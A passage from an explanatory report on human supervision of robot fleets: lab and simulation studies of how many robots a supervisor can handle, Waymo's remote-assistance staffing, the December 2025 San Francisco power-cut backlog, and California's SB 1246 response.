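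In the first 20 minutes with six robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs and pairs found 7.1. With 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. A second person helped little partly because six robots in five buildings left few useful jobs. Most of the mines were also near building entrances, and the remaining ones became harder to find.

The second person did reduce the workload. In the harder task, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure than a person working alone.

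Pairs tended to find more mines when one person ran most of the mine-sweepers. The correlation was 0.89, though it came from only a few pairs. Bombs showed no such pattern. Pairs that shared all the robots therefore seem to have benefited from dividing some of them up, which supports giving supervisors fixed responsibilities when robots have different jobs.

Whetten and colleagues then tested in simulation what a supervisor could do with spare time. Each robot's performance rose while the supervisor attended to it and fell afterwards. A supervisor with the maximum of ten robots could return to each one only when its performance had dropped to the minimum. A supervisor with fewer robots could return sooner and raise each one's performance further. Total performance was highest with five robots, which left half the supervisor's capacity free. Two supervisors with five robots each also did better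 than one with ten, even after a 20% penalty for the effort of communicating.

The model makes spare time look especially valuable. In its formulas, a robot that receives only the minimum attention reaches at most a tenth of its possible performance, so extra attention could help a great deal. A robot that already works well alone would gain much less. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model.

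### Supervisors with a poor link to one another

In a pool, supervisors also have to know who is dealing with which robot. This is easy in a control room, but supervisors in the field may have only a slow radio link to one another.

Grosh and Goodrich (2020), in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, simulated four operators, each with a swarm based in a different place. The swarms first explored, then each had to settle on a different one of eight sites. A trial succeeded if the four chose the best combination of the sites they had found.

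In the hierarchy, the operators reported their sites to a leader, who assigned each operator a site. In the team, each operator claimed the best site they knew of and told the others, starting with the nearest. If two operators claimed the same site, the one who claimed it first kept it. Grosh and Goodrich varied how long messages took to arrive and how long operators had to wait between sending them. They set each delay from 5% to 95% of the time available for communicating and ran 30 trials of every combination.

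The hierarchy performed almost perfectly when each message was delayed by up to 45% of the available time, but its performance dropped sharply at longer delays. This is expected, because a report has to reach the leader and an order has to come back. Two delays of 45% take up 90% of the time, but two of 55% take up 110%, so the order arrives too late.

The team's performance declined more gradually, and its success rate under moderately poor conditions was 30% to 40% at best. Grosh and Goodrich conclude that hierarchies suit good communication and teams suit poor communication. But when communication was poor, the team was only slightly better than the hierarchy or no different, and most differences at individual settings were not statistically significant. The simulated operators also followed fixed rules, so real people might adapt better or argue more.

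A central dispatcher who assigns calls works like the leader in this simulation, so the dispatcher needs a good link to the supervisors. When the dispatcher and supervisors can talk only occasionally, fixed groups, like MoRoCo's separate teams, are safer.

### Who helps the robotaxis

Robotaxi companies run some of the largest shared pools of supervisors. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos*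 (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October, so the ratio may have changed.

Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars' software, which can reject their advice, rather than watching particular vehicles. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants had less than two minutes per ride on average, and may have needed much less. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to reveal how often their staff intervene.

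The companies also differ in what remote staff may do. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done this only in training.

Incorrect advice can still be dangerous. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

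The companies that reported average one-way delays gave figures from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A car that has to queue for an assistant may wait hundreds of times as long. If it loses contact altogether, it typically pulls over if it can do so without help.

Delivery drones can't wait at the side of the road. Hovering for the 8.25 minutes in the example would use about 40% of a 20-minute battery, so a drone should treat a long wait like a lost link. Aviation rules may also limit how many drones each person in the pool can supervise.

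### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

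Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it is not a count of cars waiting for an assistant. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

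The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 vehicles. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). The power cut had therefore overloaded both the assistants who could free the cars and the staff who were supposed to keep the city informed.

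Network failures may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile networks. Waymo blames the slow answers on the number of requests, and the published evidence does not show how much the network contributed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The queueing example supports this view. Stopping to request help is a reasonable precaution for one car, but it can block a city's streets when hundreds of cars do it at once.

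Answering the cars' calls in the order they arrive may not clear the streets fastest either. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car blocks five more, an assistant who helps it first may free all six. The software therefore has to treat the calls as related.

### Changes after the power cut

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of calls. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there request fewer confirmations. This is a form of advance approval for a whole class of actions. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert, which should let managers act before a long queue forms. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had begun ranking problems by priority and giving its hotline staff more training. It declined to say when it would increase capacity to improve response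 times.

Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, but this rule does not cover requests from cars. Under regulations from April, companies must also report when a vehicle is immobilised and a person has to retrieve or drive it, and whether several of their vehicles stopped at the same time. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these reports, which could help regulators detect shared causes. But a car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives on does not count as immobilised.

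State legislators also considered fixed staffing ratios. One version of SB 1246 required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five vehicles. With 3,000 vehicles on the road, that would mean 600 people instead of 70. The committee's analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise five to seven automated vehicles and could handle up to nine for short periods. People supervising only three tended to micromanage. But the participants monitored vehicles continuously, so the result does not show how many people a pool needs to answer occasional calls.

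Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that fixed ratios ignore how often vehicles need help. This is right for ordinary days, since the supervisors' workload depends on the number and length of calls. But a company that bases its staffing only on the average number of calls will have too few people during a power cut. A rule could instead require each company to show how long its cars would wait if, say, a third of them called at once.

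The version that became law on 30 September 2026 appears to have dropped the ratio. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the law's requirements, which take effect in July 2028. Companies will have to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a fleetwide failure and send technicians to vehicles that remote staff can't recover. They will also need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should keep assistants from sitting idle for lack of bandwidth. But if the maximum depends on how many assistants a company employs, a company with few assistants could comply and still leave its cars in a long queue.
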